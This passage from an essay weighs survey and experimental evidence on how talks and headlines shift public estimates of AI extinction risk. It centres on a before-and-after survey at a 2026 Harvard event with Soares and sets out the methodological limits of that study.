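The nearest thing to a before-and-after study of a lecture is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for which Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a bookshop event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute in Berkeley that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, asking him to explain his views and raising counterarguments, and audience questions took another 13 minutes. The event was about as long as one Reith programme.

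About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 per cent before the talk to 56.9 per cent afterwards. The median rose from 50 to 70, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most respondents, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

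Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are easier to align. That is possible, but two experts are too few to establish a pattern. Attendees also rated their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

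Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among people who had known little. This resembles Pomeroy's feeling of having become an expert. The rise could come from learning something, but also from hearing a persuasive speaker and too little from the other side.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them was the speaker. People who have just listened to an author may want to agree with him, even anonymously, and nobody asked them again a month later. The audience was also unusual, since 93 per cent already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event shows that views can shift modestly after an hour-long talk, especially among beginners. Russell's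 listeners in 2021 probably included more beginners, but they may also have been less willing to be persuaded.

### From headlines to lectures

The results of the headline experiments can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of the lectures. Five headlines with their opening lines take perhaps a minute to read, whereas Russell spoke for about 171 minutes. If persuasion grew in proportion to time, an effect of 0.25 points would become 43 points on a scale that only goes up to five. The effect must level off somewhere, and a one-minute experiment can't show where. Researchers don't assume that even a single reading will have an effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants a packet of "Doomsday" articles partly to check that its method could detect a change.

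Russell also explained the danger of extinction, which is only mentioned in a headline. He gave reasons, answered objections and ended with a remedy, which might have left some listeners calmer than a headline would. His series covered weapons and jobs as well, so anyone who listened to all of it heard plenty about nearer dangers.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, including one by Russell and a *Wired* article that avoided existential risk and served as a baseline. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of his written argument, but experts are a poor substitute for Radio 4 listeners because many have already heard the argument and formed a view.

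Attention may matter as much as length. Online participants usually answer questions immediately after reading, while a radio listener may be cooking during the lecture. Wooldridge's audience differed even more from the participants in these experiments. Hoes and Gilardi recruited adults, who read alone, whereas Wooldridge was speaking to 11- to 17-year-olds, many of them watching with their families at Christmas. A parent's comments about the robot dog afterwards could have influenced a child as much as anything in the lecture.
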